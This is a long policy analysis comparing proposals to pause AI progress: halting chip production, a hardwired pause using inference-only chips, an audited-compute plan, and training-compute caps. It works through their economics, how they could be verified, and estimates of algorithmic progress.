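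It would also set off a rush to build factories, which the threat alone has already started. TSMC has committed more than $50 billion to three plants in Arizona and agreed to add four more by 2028, and Samsung is investing about $45 billion in Texas. According to Jacobs, the American commerce secretary wants to move about 40% of Taiwan's chip manufacturing to the United States. He has told companies to buy half their chips from American factories or face 100% tariffs on imports that breach the rule. Current projects should raise American capacity by about half by 2030, but only to around 10% of world output.

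If Taiwan's chip supply were actually cut off, other countries would presumably spend much more on making their own chips. If several of them succeeded, a later agreement to halt production would need more signatories and inspectors. A cutoff might therefore delay AI by a few years but weaken the best argument for a chip halt, which is that so few places can make the chips.

### Harm to other electronics

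Modern economies need chips for almost everything, which is a strong objection to closing every advanced factory. It is a much weaker objection to closing the memory and packaging lines, because about 88% of advanced logic production in 2025 went to phones, computers, networking equipment and other uses outside the four AI chip designers.

Some buyers might even benefit from a halt. ASML reports that memory prices at the end of 2025 were the highest in at least a decade, after demand outgrew supply, mostly because of AI. The memory stacks in AI chips use the same basic type of memory as computers and phones, so manufacturers could shift some of their capacity to ordinary memory and bring prices down.

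A halt would still be very expensive. Data-centre AI chips are also used for weather modelling, medical imaging and other scientific work, and owners would have no new chips to replace failed ones. Knaan Harpaz expects a halt to cost trillions of dollars in total but thinks it worth the cost, because existing data centres would continue to serve their customers. Much of the immediate loss would fall on chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, whose governments would have to consent to the halt and would probably want compensation. The chipmakers would lose more if the halt came later, because Nvidia's next generation of chips uses a newer manufacturing process, and Epoch AI expects AI to take a larger share of advanced logic production as a result.

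### Chips already in data centres

Knaan Harpaz accepts that developers might already have enough chips for a dangerous training run, but argues that a halt would still limit how large the biggest runs could become. He also thinks governments could negotiate wider limits more easily with a moratorium in force. That is plausible if rivals join the halt, but a country that stops its own supply while others keep building gives up part of its bargaining power.

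MIRI researchers have come to treat existing chips as more important over time. Scher and Abecassis helped write the moratorium proposal of July 2025 and, four months later, the MIRI draft agreement, which relies mainly on a training cap. Nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would need, but factories have kept making chips since then, so a production halt that might have been enough on its own in 2025 is less likely to be enough now.

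### Factories in China and elsewhere

A halt also gets harder as more countries learn to make advanced chips. China's CXMT had 10% of the market for ordinary memory chips in the second quarter of 2026, up from 4% a year earlier, according to Counterpoint Research. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) describes SMIC as closing in on Samsung in contract chipmaking. The United States, Europe and several Asian countries are paying companies to build factories at home. ASML attributes this to governments' desire for "technological sovereignty", meaning secure supplies and their own technical expertise.

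None of this will quickly produce a second TSMC. *If Anyone Builds It* estimates that even a technologically advanced country would need more than ten years to copy the whole supply chain. Barnett wants governments to use that time to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment, at least to countries unlikely to accept inspections later. But China has some influence over the same supply chain. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, which ASML needs for magnets in its machines, then suspended the restrictions for a year as part of a trade agreement with the United States.

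Any lasting halt would therefore need China's consent. Knaan Harpaz argues that China should want one, because a country that is behind benefits when everyone stops. A Chinese negotiator might object that the United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, and that a halt would preserve this advantage just as Chinese chipmakers were catching up. China might ask for something in return, such as limits on how American companies use their existing chips, which would add a training cap to the agreement.

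If China refused, the United States and its allies could still stop most of the world's production, but Chinese factories would gain customers and keep improving. Knaan Harpaz concedes that the United States might then have reason to consider confrontation, including military action. Such a confrontation would carry many of the dangers of a war over Taiwan, which an agreed halt is meant to avoid.

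## The case for letting factories run under new rules

A chip halt would leave developers free to train on every chip they already have, while a training cap would become more tempting to break as developers acquired more chips. Two plans from 2026 are meant to avoid both problems. Under the hardwired pause, which a group of academics proposed in October, factories would make AI chips that can run models but are of little use for training them. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July, would let the United States and China keep making ordinary AI chips, but in sites that inspectors audit.

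### The hardwired pause

According to the science magazine Nautilus, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions wrote the working paper behind the hardwired pause. Nautilus interviewed two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, who also summarised the plan in the Indian newspaper Mint with the economist Barry Eichengreen.

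Governments would stop production of what the researchers call training-capable chips, the kind Nvidia now sells for large data centres. Factories would make inference-only chips instead, and owners would retire their old chips as the new ones arrived. The researchers think such a pause could last ten years or more, depending on how quickly training methods improve.

The plan would avoid much of the economic damage of a chip halt, because people could keep using existing models and chipmakers would still have something to sell. It would also make smuggling less of a worry. Krueger (2026) points out in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that nobody could use an inference-only chip to advance the frontier, even after stealing or seizing it. Krueger, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal, also co-wrote the paper.

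### What an inference-only chip can't do

Training repeats three steps. The chip runs an example forward through the model's layers to get an output, works backward through the layers to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error, and then changes the weights. Inference needs only the forward step. Holliday told Nautilus that an inference-only chip would restrict the operations that training needs and specialise in those that inference needs. It could also be designed to run only models that had passed agreed safety standards.

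The backward step uses nearly the same arithmetic as the forward step, so designers can't just leave out a "training circuit". They could store the weights in memory that nobody can rewrite, which would prevent the last step. They could also slow the connections between chips, which large training runs depend on. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) discusses a proposal to limit these connections to less than one gigabyte per second outside an authorised group of chips. No chips had such a limit built in at the time, and startups had already trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. Slow connections alone would therefore be a weak barrier to training small models, though nobody has shown that frontier models can be trained this way.

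Chipmakers already sell hardware for inference, but most of it is not limited to inference. A chip answers a request in two phases. It first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic, and then produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, at a speed that depends mostly on how fast it can read its memory. According to *Tools For The Job*, several manufacturers have begun to use different hardware for each phase. Nvidia paid $20 billion for Groq's inference unit and now combines Groq's processors, which generate the answers, with its own general-purpose chips, which process the prompts. Those general-purpose chips can still train models, so a hardwired pause would need a replacement for them as well.

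### Chips that contain one model

The researchers' main example of an inference-only chip is one built for a single model. Taalas, a startup in Toronto, already makes one called the HC1, which contains Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta model with eight billion weights. An ordinary AI chip has to keep fetching weights from memory, and moving data takes about 90% of its energy. In the HC1, the weights are part of the circuit. According to the company's chief executive, a single transistor can store four bits and do the multiplication that goes with them. Taalas claims the HC1 runs at about 17,000 tokens per second for each user, 74 times the speed of Nvidia's H200, but nobody had independently tested this when *Hardwired* reported it.

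The owner of a model-specific chip can't switch it to a new model without changing the silicon. The chip also needs neither high-bandwidth memory nor advanced packaging, so governments could close the memory and packaging lines that mostly serve AI while letting logic factories make these chips. Inspectors would still have to check that the factories made only approved designs.

Frontier models are much larger than Llama 3.1 8B, though. A model with a trillion weights would need about 125 chips of the HC1's capacity working together. Fixing the weights also saves only part of the cost of inference. As *Physical Foundation Models* (2026) explains, the chip still has to store and move the intermediate results the model keeps during a conversation. These grow as the conversation gets longer, so the savings may be smaller for AI agents that work on a task for hours.

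Few companies today would want a chip that can run only one frontier model, because a better model usually appears within months. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday argue in Mint that a pause would remove this problem. If no new frontier model were coming for ten years, a chip built for the best existing one would stay useful for as long as it worked.

If a model built into a chip turned out to be dangerous, it would be hard to replace. Ansari found that Amazon's cloud service, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all publish procedures for withdrawing a model, at least in some circumstances. An operator using general-purpose chips can load a different model the same day. The owner of a model-specific chip could only switch it off or put filters around it until a replacement arrived. Governments would have to be very sure a model was safe before letting factories build millions of copies of it into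 hardware.

The HC1 also has some rewritable memory for adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust the built-in model. This makes the chip more useful to customers, but it could also help a developer evade the rules. The developer could train adapters on a small hidden cluster, use many permitted chips to produce the outputs that reinforcement learning needs, and load the improved adapters after each round. Such training probably could not make the model much stronger in every respect, but it might add dangerous skills, so the approval process would have to cover adapters as well as models.

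A hardwired pause would also keep adding chips that are especially good at improving models through longer reasoning. Holliday argues that it would still prevent recursive self-improvement through training, in which AI systems train better successors, because no model could use these chips to train another. But AI systems running on the chips could still look for better training methods, which somebody might use on hidden chips or after the pause.

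### Governing the chips that already exist

Inference-only chips would not arrive quickly. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that new hardware usually takes years to design and manufacture, and even longer to replace what is already in use. Much of the existing hardware is also fairly new, so owners would not want to throw it away.

For its first few years, a hardwired pause would therefore combine a chip halt with a training cap. Fithian told Nautilus that owners could configure existing chips in ways that make training difficult and that others can verify, but that the verification tools would probably take some time to become reliable.

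One of these tools is a power meter. When thousands of chips train a model together, they calculate and exchange data in step, which leaves a pattern in the electricity supply. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that a meter outside the chips could usually spot such training within a day, even when someone tried to disguise it as inference. The most successful disguise nearly doubled the compute needed. But the method relies on chips working in step, so it could miss the inference part of reinforcement learning.

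If rivals did not trust the checks, states could switch their chips off as a last resort, but as Barnett points out, they would lose the income from inference. This would remove the main attraction of the hardwired pause just as it was starting. The plan therefore depends on fairly good monitoring in its early years, though it would need much less later.

Some training could continue. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday suggest in Mint that countries could run "scientific preserves", international sites where researchers would use training-capable chips for declared work that others could inspect. These might allow useful work in medicine or AI safety. They would also maintain some expertise in training, which would help researchers after the pause but also anyone who wanted to break it.

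### An incomplete census

Mint concedes that countries might not keep up a pause unless someone first made a sufficiently complete census of existing chips. Krueger is confident about this and says the group's analysis suggests governments could locate and govern more than 99.9% of those chips.

Fithian's explanation in Nautilus is that AI chips are expensive and leave records wherever they go. An American company that buys $10 million of computer equipment will report the purchase to the tax authorities so that it can deduct the cost. At 2025 prices, $10 million would buy about 320 H100s, which would take about four months to reach 10^24 FLOP at 30% of their rated speed. Tax records could therefore reveal fairly small privately owned clusters. They would be much less useful for finding chips that a government had bought for itself, and a rival would have to trust that the records were genuine.

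A lot depends on whether the census really accounts for 99.9% of chips. If the world had 20 million H100-equivalents, the missing 0.1% would be 20,000. Running for 90 days at 30% of their rated speed, these could do a training run about a tenth the size of Grok 4's. By Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, about a million chips might be unaccounted for. A million H100-equivalents in one hidden project could do a run more than four times the size of Grok 4's in the same time. The missing chips would actually belong to many owners, most of whom have nothing to hide, but even a small error in the census could matter.

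Fithian answers that cheating on the necessary scale would be hard to hide. He estimates that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for four to six months to train GPT-6 Astra, its most advanced released model, in a data centre larger than Central Park. To go well beyond Astra, a cheat would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years, and would have to convince everyone that the chips were being used for something else. He adds that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. Epoch AI, however, estimates that the two had roughly the same amount at the end of 2025, and that amount is several times what Fithian says Astra needed. A government would not need hidden chips to cheat if it could use its declared ones without being noticed.

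The scale argument also weakens with time. If training methods kept improving threefold a year, the 20,000 hidden chips could match Grok 4 in a 90-day run after a little over two years. Improvement would probably slow during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. But even slower gains could add up over ten years, and the authors accept that more efficient methods would make cheating easier to hide.

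The case for capping training runs while chip factories keep operating relies partly on the United States and China having to deal with each other again. In a repeated game, a player who cheats gains something now but loses the benefits of cooperation later. Suppose a government that cheats gains *G* once and loses *L* in every later year, and that it values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before. It does better to keep the agreement if *G* is less than *dL*/(1 − *d*). With *d* at 0.9, cheating is the better choice only if the gain is more than nine times the yearly loss. This assumes that the victim can still retaliate, which might not be true if secret development gave the cheater a decisive lead.

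### Ten years with the same market leaders

The authors also warn in Mint that frontier developers could become "privileged monopolists" unless regulation stopped them from exploiting their position. Shortly before the working paper came out, critics made a similar objection to AI freezes in general. In WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026), David Bellamy, of the Institute of Foundation Models in the United Arab Emirates, estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind OpenAI's and Anthropic's. The institute could not catch up during a freeze. Nick Frosst, co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, thinks a privately coordinated slowdown would lock in the lead of the laboratories that already have the most compute, money and customers.

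Four consumers have also sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI down. A government-imposed pause would not be a private agreement, but it would help a company six months behind just as little.

A hardwired pause could strengthen the leading companies further. If factories built one company's model into millions of chips, customers could not switch to a competitor without buying new hardware. Regulators might cap prices, or make developers license their models to any chipmaker on the same terms. They would also have to decide which models to approve. Approval would be worth an enormous amount of money, so the losing companies would surely challenge the decision.

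Holliday thinks the hardest part may be political will. Krueger believes it is already growing in the United States, where voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures on data centres in November 2026. He interprets the results as support for a pause on AI development. But people may oppose a data centre because of its noise or its effect on their power bills. A hardwired pause would also need many data centres for its new chips.

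### Plan A

The AI Futures Project, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo heads, became known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which uncontrolled AI progress ends badly for humanity. *Plan A* describes how the world might avoid that outcome. In this plan, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. AI continues to improve until 2035, when it reaches the level of top human experts. The two countries then pause frontier development until 2040.

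*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) outlines how the two countries would check on each other. Each would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Developers could train models only in audited clusters, and research would be open to scrutiny. The MIRI draft from Scher and colleagues would stop new training far below the level of today's best models. *Plan A* would allow much stronger AI than exists now, as long as both countries could see how it was being developed.

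Kokotajlo told Semafor that he and his colleagues are "not exactly de-growthers". They want the economic benefits of AI, which is a reason to keep the factories running, but they also want the industry to have time to make development safe.

### Why more hardware might be safer than better methods

*Plan A* favours growth through hardware over growth through better methods, because a country can hide a new algorithm far more easily than a new data centre.

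Suppose the two countries have 100 units of compute in declared sites, and a hidden project has one. If the declared hardware grows tenfold, the declared sites have 1,000 units and the hidden project still has one. If instead a new method makes training ten times as efficient, the declared sites can do what used to take 1,000 units, but once the method leaks, the hidden project can do what used to take ten. The declared sites gain the same amount either way, but the hidden project becomes more dangerous only in the second case.

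Open research makes this preference more important. If the two countries share their methods so that neither has to fear a secret breakthrough, anyone with hidden chips can use those methods too. New chips don't spread this way, as long as inspectors track each one from the factory.

The argument fails if they can't. If a country diverted 1% of all new chips, its hidden stock would grow along with the declared one, and it could benefit from better methods as well. A hidden project with 1% of the roughly 16 million H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025 could have done a training run of Grok 4's size in about four months. *Plan A* therefore needs good controls at the factories, as a hardwired pause does.

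Slowing down research on methods may also be difficult while AI becomes as good as the best human experts, because such systems would presumably be very good at AI research. In audited data centres, governments could limit what developers ask them to do, but would have to tighten these limits as the models improved.

### Data centres that the other side can destroy

By 2035 the two countries would have enormous numbers of chips that could train more powerful AI. If the agreement broke down, either could use them to race ahead. *Plan A* therefore requires that hardware built after the deal can be destroyed if the deal fails.

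Under *Plan A* the chips would remain dangerous, so safety would depend on where they were and whether someone could destroy them in time. The hardwired pause instead uses inference-only chips, which are meant to be harmless wherever they end up.

The chips that existed before the deal would be an exception. AI 2027 projected that the stock of chips would grow 2.25-fold a year for the two years after the end of 2025. If it kept growing at that rate, it would reach about 180 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, enough for hundreds of simultaneous runs on the scale of Grok 4. If the total continued to grow at the same rate under the deal, these older chips would make up less than a tenth of it after three years. A country that abandoned the agreement would then lose most of its computing power, though what remained could still be dangerous, especially if methods had improved.

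Before destroying hardware on this scale, each government would need to know that the agreement had failed, and that the evidence did not come from a faulty sensor or a forged report. If it waited too long, the other government might already have trained a powerful model and copied its weights elsewhere. If it acted on a false alarm, it would destroy a large part of both economies' AI services. The threat alone might still deter a government from seizing chips, because it would gain little from chips it expected to lose.

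### Objections to Plan A and to treaties in general

People can support a pause without believing that superintelligent AI will inevitably destroy humanity. Semafor reports that some accelerationists, who want AI to develop as quickly as possible, dismiss *Plan A* because they don't believe this. But someone who thought the chance of it was one in ten might reasonably accept a five-year delay to reduce the risk, especially as the plan lets AI become very capable first.

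*Agreements Have a Clock* objects that compute would keep growing during the pause even if nobody cheated, so a country that secretly resumed development in 2039 would reach the frozen frontier faster than if it had resumed in 2035. How long an agreement could last depends on how much warning the other country needs. Destroyable data centres partly answer the objection, because a country that cheated at a declared site could lose it once its rival noticed, but they don't help against a hidden site.

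Other critics doubt that any treaty would work. Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* cites the record of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Five countries were recognised nuclear powers when it was ratified, and four more have acquired the bomb since. The paper argues that most American allies gave up the idea of acquiring one because they expected the United States to defend them, not because of the treaty. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday see the same history as a reason to try. Four new nuclear powers in more than fifty years may well be fewer than there would have been without a treaty. But one country with a secret superintelligence could do far more damage than one with a few warheads, so an AI agreement might need a better record.

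Both plans also depend on China. In December 2026, International Business Times' *OpenAI And Anthropic Want To Slow AI* reported that Chinese researchers were resisting calls from the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down, and preferred targeted safeguards. Holliday told Nautilus that the working paper covers only a pause that both the United States and China want, provided each can verify the other's compliance. He thinks the United States could pause alone for some time, though not for the full ten years, and that this might encourage China to join.

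### The chips left at the end

| | Hardwired pause | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| New chips during the pause | Inference-only | Training-capable, in audited sites |
| Chips from before the deal | Registered and monitored, then retired | Declared and audited |
| Length of the pause | About ten years | Five years, from 2035 to 2040 |
| Hardware at a planned end | Many inference-only chips and few that can train | A very large stock that can train |
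| Hardware if the deal fails | Inference-only chips, plus any old chips not yet retired or still hidden | Chips from before the deal and hidden chips, if the destruction works |

If both plans went as intended, developers in 2040 could start training under *Plan A* with far more hardware than they had when the pause began. Even if the stock only doubled every two years, it would be almost six times as large after five years. If it grew 2.25-fold a year, it would be nearly 58 times as large.

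After a hardwired pause, developers would first have to buy new training-capable chips. This might not take long, because the factories would still be running. If the factories could return to an old design immediately and make as many chips as in 2025, the first chips would ship after about 16 weeks, and about another week of production would be enough for a training run the size of Grok 4's. Replacing the whole 2025 stock would take about a year and a half. Both times would be shorter if the factories had expanded during the pause to make inference-only chips.

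Some companies might not want the pause to end. A model-specific chip could still run its old model in 2036, but customers would probably leave for a better model as soon as one became available. The chip's owner would therefore have a commercial reason to ask governments to extend the pause by a few years.

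## Which pause slows capabilities more

Under a chip halt, developers can still improve their methods and give a larger share of their existing chips to the largest training runs. Under a cap on training FLOP, they can't make runs larger than the cap, but they can use a growing supply of chips to research better methods. How much progress continues under each pause depends on how fast methods improve, how much the largest runs' share of chips can rise, and how fast the chip supply grows if production continues.

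### A three-year example

Suppose, for illustration, that the installed stock grows 2.2-fold a year, algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, and the largest training run keeps the same share of the stock if nobody pauses. Without a pause, the stock is 10.6 times as large after three years and methods are 27 times as efficient, so the largest run's effective compute has risen about 287-fold.

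| | Size of largest run | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | × 10.6 | × 27 | × 287 |
| Chip halt, same share for the largest run | × 1 | × 27 | × 27 |
| Chip halt, four times the share | × 4 | × 27 | × 108 |
| FLOP cap at the size of today's largest run | × 1 | × 27 | × 27 |
| Stop on all capability work | × 1 | × 1 | × 1 |

The chip halt slows capabilities as much as the FLOP cap if developers can't raise the share of compute that goes to the largest training run, and less if they can. A stop on all capability work slows them far more than either, provided everyone obeys it.

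A 287-fold rise in effective compute does not make an AI 287 times as useful. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied how effective compute affects the length of software tasks that AI agents complete half the time. Their estimate implies that a tenfold increase in effective compute makes these tasks about 2.8 times as long. An AI that now manages one-hour tasks would then manage 13-hour tasks after three years without a pause, about eight-hour tasks under a chip halt with the larger share, and tasks of between four and five hours under the FLOP cap. The estimate comes from only two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, and the gains show some signs of leveling off in the largest models.

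### Faster growth in chips

The 2.2-fold figure comes from Epoch AI, which estimates that OpenAI's yearly spending on compute rose from about $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. This is one company's spending, and a dollar buys more computing power each year. The world's stock of computing power has grown faster, about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped twice as much TPU computing power as in the second, according to Epoch AI. The number of chips rose by about 65%, and the rest of the increase came from a shift to more powerful ones.

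*From AGI to ASI* (2026) reaches a similar result with a different calculation. It multiplies a 1.5-fold yearly gain in computing power per dollar by 2.5-fold growth in investment and threefold growth in efficiency, and rounds the product down to tenfold a year. At that rate, effective compute would rise a thousandfold in three years.

Growth could also slow. Epoch AI expects each tenfold increase in a developer's compute to add about a year to the time between planning a project and deploying the result, because developers have to build larger data centres, power plants and eventually chip factories. Annual growth would then fall from 2.2-fold to about 1.8-fold, and the stock would grow less than sixfold in three years. Chip sales in 2026 showed little sign of this slowdown.

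The next table repeats the example with other inputs. Each figure is the rise in effective compute after three years.

| Efficiency growth per year | No pause, stock × 2.2 a year | No pause, stock × 3.3 a year | Chip halt with the same share, or FLOP cap | Chip halt with four times the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| × 2.1 | 99 | 333 | 9 | 37 |
| × 3 | 287 | 970 | 27 | 108 |
| × 6 | 2,300 | 7,800 | 216 | 864 |

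Faster chip growth makes both pauses more valuable, because there is more growth to prevent. More progress continues under either pause if efficiency grows faster. If methods improved sixfold a year, developers under a chip halt could make more progress than developers in the original example would make with no pause.

The figures without a pause are probably too low because they hold the largest run's share of the stock constant. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, faster than the stock. If that continued and efficiency grew threefold a year, effective compute would rise almost 3,400-fold in three years.

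### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The usual threefold figure comes from a 2024 analysis of hundreds of language models by Ho and colleagues, who found that methods became about 2.83 times as efficient each year between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to rebuild that total from individual innovations and reached 2.1-fold a year. Whitfill and colleagues estimated about 3.5-fold from the growth in task length, with a 95% interval from roughly 2 to 37. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of "maybe ~4x/year", and *From AGI to ASI* cites an estimate of about sixfold for modern models.

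The closeness of several of these numbers is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that the estimates rely on limited data and doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of these assumptions could change some estimates nearly tenfold. Ho's total would also be too low if, among models from the same year, those with better methods tended to use more compute, and too high if they tended to use less. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument that correcting for this kind of bias may cut the total about tenfold, which would leave growth of roughly twofold a year. Epoch AI adds that most of the gain may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Developers could presumably keep improving their data under either pause.

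MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher range, 16- to 60-fold a year. It covers models from 2023 to 2025 that reached some level of capability with less training compute than any earlier model, and it includes gains from post-training. It therefore measures how quickly developers can reduce the compute needed to match existing capabilities. Matching them may be easier than advancing the frontier, because developers know the goal is reachable and can sometimes train on a stronger model's outputs.

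### A cap below the frontier

Catching up through better training methods matters most under a low cap, such as the 10^24 FLOP in the MIRI draft. Grok 4's training run, at 5 × 10^26 FLOP, was 500 times as large. If better methods raise efficiency by a factor of *g* each year, a run at the cap would match one of Grok 4's size after ln(500) / ln(*g*) years.

| Estimate | Efficiency growth per year | Years until a 10^24 FLOP run matches today's 5 × 10^26 |
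|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | × 2.1 | 8.4 |
| Ho and colleagues | × 2.83 | 6.0 |
| The three-year example | × 3 | 5.7 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | × 3.5 | 5.0 |
| Amodei's guess | × 4 | 4.5 |
| The estimate in *From AGI to ASI* | × 6 | 3.5 |
| MIRI, low end | × 16 | 2.2 |
| MIRI, high end | × 60 | 1.5 |

Until then, a low cap works almost like a complete stop on pre-training. Any new model within the limit would be worse than the models people already have, so developers could advance only through the small amount of post-training the draft allows or by letting existing models reason for longer. Once a permitted run can match the old frontier, progress resumes at the rate at which methods improve.

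This delay lasts much longer than three years on most of the estimates, but only 18 months at the top of MIRI's range. The high figures come from years when developers could run any experiments they wanted and had stronger models to learn from. Progress would probably be slower under the draft, particularly with its research ban. Without such a ban, the cap would keep weakening. Barnett warns in *The Closing Window* that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if methods improved enough for one consumer graphics chip to train a dangerous model.

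### Moving existing chips into training

The example assumes that developers could quadruple the largest run's share of the stock, which seems realistic. Epoch AI expects that if growth in developers' stocks slowed, they could still expand training runs fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger fraction of their compute. If their stocks kept growing 2.2-fold a year, that fraction would have to rise 2.3-fold over one year or 5.2-fold over two.

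If the stock of chips stopped growing, training runs growing fivefold a year would use up the room for a fourfold increase in about ten months. The largest runs could therefore grow as fast as before for most of the first year of a chip halt.

OpenAI uses about half of its compute for development and less than a tenth of that half for final training runs, so final runs probably take around 5% of the total. To quadruple that share, OpenAI could take chips from experiments, which might slow the search for better methods, or from inference, which would cost it revenue. A 90-day run on all 1.7 million H100-equivalents OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could have been nearly eight times the size of Grok 4's.

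Other developers may have less compute to divert from their customers. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reports that, according to one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan also quotes a filing in which Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research, training or customers. Anthropic warns in the same filing that if its needs change, it may hold infrastructure poorly suited to them.

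Gan's economic model can be used to estimate how much reallocating compute would weaken a chip halt. In its main scenario, half of a laboratory's compute goes to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Compute doubles every six months, and the pace of research rises with the square root of the compute used for it. At full speed, the laboratory needs 18 months to go from an AI that automates coding to one that outperforms top experts.

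If a chip halt froze the stock at the start, the same equations give about 32 months. They give about 23 months if the laboratory also moved all the compute its customers use to capability research, so reallocation would undo nearly two thirds of the delay. Gan's inputs are judgments about a future scenario, so these figures illustrate how such a response could work rather than predict how long it would take.

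### Chips and data centres in the pipeline

A chip halt also takes effect slowly. If governments had stopped logic production at the end of 2025 but let factories finish the wafers they had started, the factories would have produced chips for about 16 more weeks. At that year's average rate, they would have made 3.3 million H100-equivalents, on top of the 4 to 8 million already sold but not yet running. Together these chips would have increased the running stock by 46% to 94%, which takes six to ten months when the stock grows 2.2-fold a year.

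Some of the chips would have to wait for data centres to be built. According to Epoch AI, a data centre costing around $3 billion usually takes one to two years from planning to use, and the largest take two to three, although xAI built its Colossus data centre in 122 days. The stock of installed chips could therefore keep rising for a year or more after the last chip left the factory. A new cutting-edge chip factory takes four to five years, so a three-year halt would prevent hardly any production from factories that companies had not yet begun.

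With these chips included, effective compute in the example would rise about 160- to 210-fold under a chip halt with the larger share, instead of 108-fold. Without a pause, it would rise 287-fold if the share stayed the same, or about 1,150-fold if developers quadrupled the share in that case too. A chip halt would therefore still make a large difference after three years, though much of it would come late.

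A FLOP cap can take effect with the next run a developer starts, if inspectors are ready to check. For a pause of six months or a year, that speed is a strong advantage over a chip halt. Developers who saw the cap coming could begin large runs early, so the rule would have to specify whether they may finish them.

### How much compute new methods need

So far the example has assumed that methods improve threefold a year regardless of how many chips researchers have. If better methods depend on ever-larger experiments, a chip halt also slows progress in methods, while a FLOP cap lets the number of experiments grow. Whether progress depends on experiments in this way is the most important disagreement in comparing the two pauses.

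The main evidence that developing methods takes little compute is Barnett (2025), *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, which Scher cites on hidden research. The study lists 36 pre-training innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, including those carried over from earlier versions of the two models. For each one, Barnett found the paper that introduced or tested it and, where the paper gave enough detail, added up the FLOP of its experiments and noted the combined speed of the chips.

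An innovation can take very little total computation to develop but still need a lot of hardware. The researchers who invented the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, used a total of 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight chips from 2016. Developing ZeRO, a way to spread the training of a large model across many chips, took almost no FLOP but required hardware equivalent to 50 H100s. Nine of the 36 innovations needed negligible FLOP. Most of those nine do the same calculation faster, so researchers could test them without training a whole model.

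Barnett then asked which of the innovations researchers could have developed under two kinds of limit, one on the total FLOP a researcher or company may use in a given period and one on the hardware it may own. A FLOP limit equal to the training compute of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out about half of them, as would a hardware limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically unless they are very tight.

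Neither pause is as strict as those limits. The MIRI draft caps single runs, while Barnett counts all the experiments in a paper together. Even counted that way, none of the 36 innovations needed 10^24 FLOP, and 24 needed less than 10^22, the level below which the draft requires no approval for a run. A chip halt would have been looser still, since no paper used more hardware than the equivalent of about 480 H100s, a tiny fraction of what a large developer has now.

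The requirements are rising, however. For innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the FLOP used grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38) and the hardware used grew 2.14-fold (1.44 to 2.76). If these trends continued to 2028, a typical innovation would need about 10^24 FLOP and 1,000 H100s, and a 10^24 FLOP cap might then begin to slow research. At the same growth rate, a typical innovation would not need as much hardware as OpenAI had at the end of 2025 until about 2038.

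The papers leave out much of the compute that developers use, so a chip halt may do more than the slight harm to research that their results imply. They seldom report failed experiments, and later teams may need far more compute to check that a method works in a large model. Barnett also covers only pre-training innovations that became public. OpenAI's heavy spending on experiments suggests that they matter a great deal to a leading developer. However, researchers with fewer chips would choose their experiments more carefully and abandon weak ideas sooner.

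### Gains that appear only in large runs

Barnett also counts every innovation equally, although a few may account for most of the progress. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team looked at the largest advances and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The team reports that researchers could not simply scale these advances up from small versions and needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate them.

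Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest why. They removed modern improvements from small transformers one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most improvements had cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the change from the older LSTM design to the transformer, cut it by a factor of 7.9 at small scale, compared with the 21.7 predicted by multiplying the separate savings.

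In tests at different model sizes, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, the gap between the LSTM and an early transformer is about 352-fold. The switch from the LSTM to the transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against training data together account for 88% of the total reconstructed gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

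On this evidence, much of the apparent improvement in methods comes from using the same methods in bigger runs. A developer whose runs had stayed at 10^16 FLOP would have gained only about 20-fold in a decade, or 1.35-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect limits on chip supply or training to slow algorithmic progress, perhaps substantially. Researchers might also overlook a valuable idea because it looked unimpressive in a small test.

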